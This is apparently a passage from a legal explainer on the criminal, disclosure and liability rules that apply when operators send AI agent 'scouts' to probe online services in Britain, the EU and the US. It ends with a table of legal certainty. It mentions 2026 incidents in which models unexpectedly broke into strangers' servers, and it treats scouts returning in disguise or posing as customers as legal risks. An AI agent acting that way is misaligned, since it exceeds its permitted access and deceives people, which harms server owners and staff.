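The protection covers only what the policy permits. Many policies exclude tricking staff, overloading a service or accessing other people's data, and some prohibit automated scanning. The protection also doesn't extend to a supplier's server, because the supplier has made no such promise. An operator should therefore use software to restrict the scout to the systems and actions the policy permits.

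### The Computer Misuse Act in Britain

British law is stricter. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence doesn't require damage, theft or a technical barrier, and there is no general defence for security research.

Ordinary visits are lawful because someone who opens a website to the public implicitly consents to them, but that consent has limits. In DPP v Lennon (2006), the High Court ruled that the owner of an email server consents to normal email but not to a flood of messages intended to disrupt the server.

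Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a tsunami appeal online and then began to worry that he had used a phishing site. To check, he entered an address that tried to reach folders outside the public part of the site. The site was real, and its monitoring raised an alarm. In 2005 a London magistrates' court found him guilty under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and fined him £400, though the judge expressed regret. A scout that made the same check could expose its operator to the same charge.

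The government has promised to change the law. Security minister Dan Jarvis said in December 2025 that the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026, members of Parliament proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have required reviews of the Act. They withdrew the amendments after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May, the government announced that the reform would be part of a National Security Bill.

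The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes the plans at the time, based on accounts from people whom officials had briefed. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming it. They would have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which only about 300 people held. They would also have to carry out the tests personally, and the proposals didn't address AI agents, so an accredited operator who used a scout might not qualify.

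Parliament has since passed the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, but the title alone doesn't show whether the Act contains the promised defence. An operator should get the owner's permission before probing a British server, unless it can identify a defence in force that covers its test.

### Researchers' protections in the European Union

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets a narrower minimum. Member states must criminalise intentionally accessing a system without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. The directive's introduction adds that breaking terms of service shouldn't be the sole basis for criminal liability. National laws can go further, so a scout that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

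Protection for researchers also varies by country. Since 2023, Belgium has had a legal safe harbour for people who look for flaws without the owner's permission. They must act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Dutch prosecutors instead follow guidance to consider whether the research served the public interest and was proportionate, which gives researchers less certainty than a statute would.

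Portugal added a defence to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It covers research that is limited to finding flaws, causes no damage and leads to a prompt report. It excludes methods such as phishing, password theft and deceiving people, so it probably wouldn't cover a scout that posed as a customer to get an employee's help.

These protections apply to people who search for flaws and report them, so they don't give operators a general right to send scouts. Many operators only want to know whether a service is safe for their own agent.

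### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

A scout that writes to someone in the EU may also have to reveal that it is an AI system. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. This requirement has applied since August 2, 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026).

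The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the regulation gave existing generative systems until December 2 to meet a separate requirement to mark AI-generated content. That deadline has also passed.

The duty to inform people has two main exceptions. The first applies when a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The second covers systems that the law authorizes to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, subject to safeguards. A company that sends a scout to look for fraud needs this legal authorization to qualify for the second exception.

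The Act separately excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A company's routine security checks would probably not qualify.

Article 50 covers AI systems that interact with people, so it requires a scout to disclose that it is an AI if it emails a developer or chats with a seller, but not if it only requests pages. The duty falls on the provider, which may be the company that sells the agent, or the operator if it built the scout for its own use. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, lists fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

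### Who answers when a scout harms someone else

An AI agent can't be sued or prosecuted, so responsibility falls on people and companies. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended. If a scout unexpectedly broke into a stranger's server, as models did in the 2026 incidents, prosecutors would have trouble proving that its operator intended the break-in. Proving intent would be easier if the operator had seen the scout do this before and let it continue.

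The victim of an accident would more likely sue for negligence. They would generally have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm that the law compensates. After the incidents of 2026, an operator could hardly argue that a scout leaving its test was unforeseeable. But the victim may still lose, because many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

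Under a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

The model's developer might share responsibility, for example if it failed to warn its customers about a known danger. Its contract with the operator may settle which of them finally pays, but doesn't normally prevent an outsider from suing either one. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling didn't address negligence or similar claims, so it leaves this question open.

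The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim against a manufacturer for injury, property damage or lost personal data without proving negligence, though they must show that the product was defective. Companies can't use it to claim for their own losses, so it wouldn't help a business whose server was damaged by a scout.

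US law could change as well. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news outlet Transformer published in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. None had become law by December 4. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a scout broke into a company's server, the company could then have a clearer claim against the model's developer. All three proposals would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

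### How certain the answers are

| What the scout or its operator does | Main legal question | How certain the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a lawfully obtained package in an isolated sandbox | Does the licence or copyright law restrict the test? | High: normally lawful |
| Reads a public page | Has the owner opened the page to everyone? | Fairly high: normally lawful, though hiQ doesn't bind every US court |
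| Ignores a site's terms | Did the operator agree to them? | High that a breach can lead to a lawsuit if it agreed; lower if the site only posted a link |
| Returns in disguise after a refusal | Does the refusal withdraw permission, and does the disguise matter? | Low, especially behind a login |
| Uses an invented account | Is breaking the terms also unauthorised access? | Moderate in the US: probably not a federal crime, but often a breach of contract; lower elsewhere |
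| Probes a server without permission | Did the scout seek access that the owner hadn't allowed? | High that this is risky in Britain; moderate in the US; varies across the EU |
| Probes a server under a safe harbour | Did the scout stay within the published rules? | Fairly high against the company that made the promise; lower against anyone else |
| Writes to someone in the EU without revealing that it is AI | Does Article 50 apply, and who is the provider? | High that the duty is in force; moderate on who must meet it |
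| Harms a third party by accident | Did the operator or developer take reasonable care? | Low, because courts have decided few cases about AI agents |
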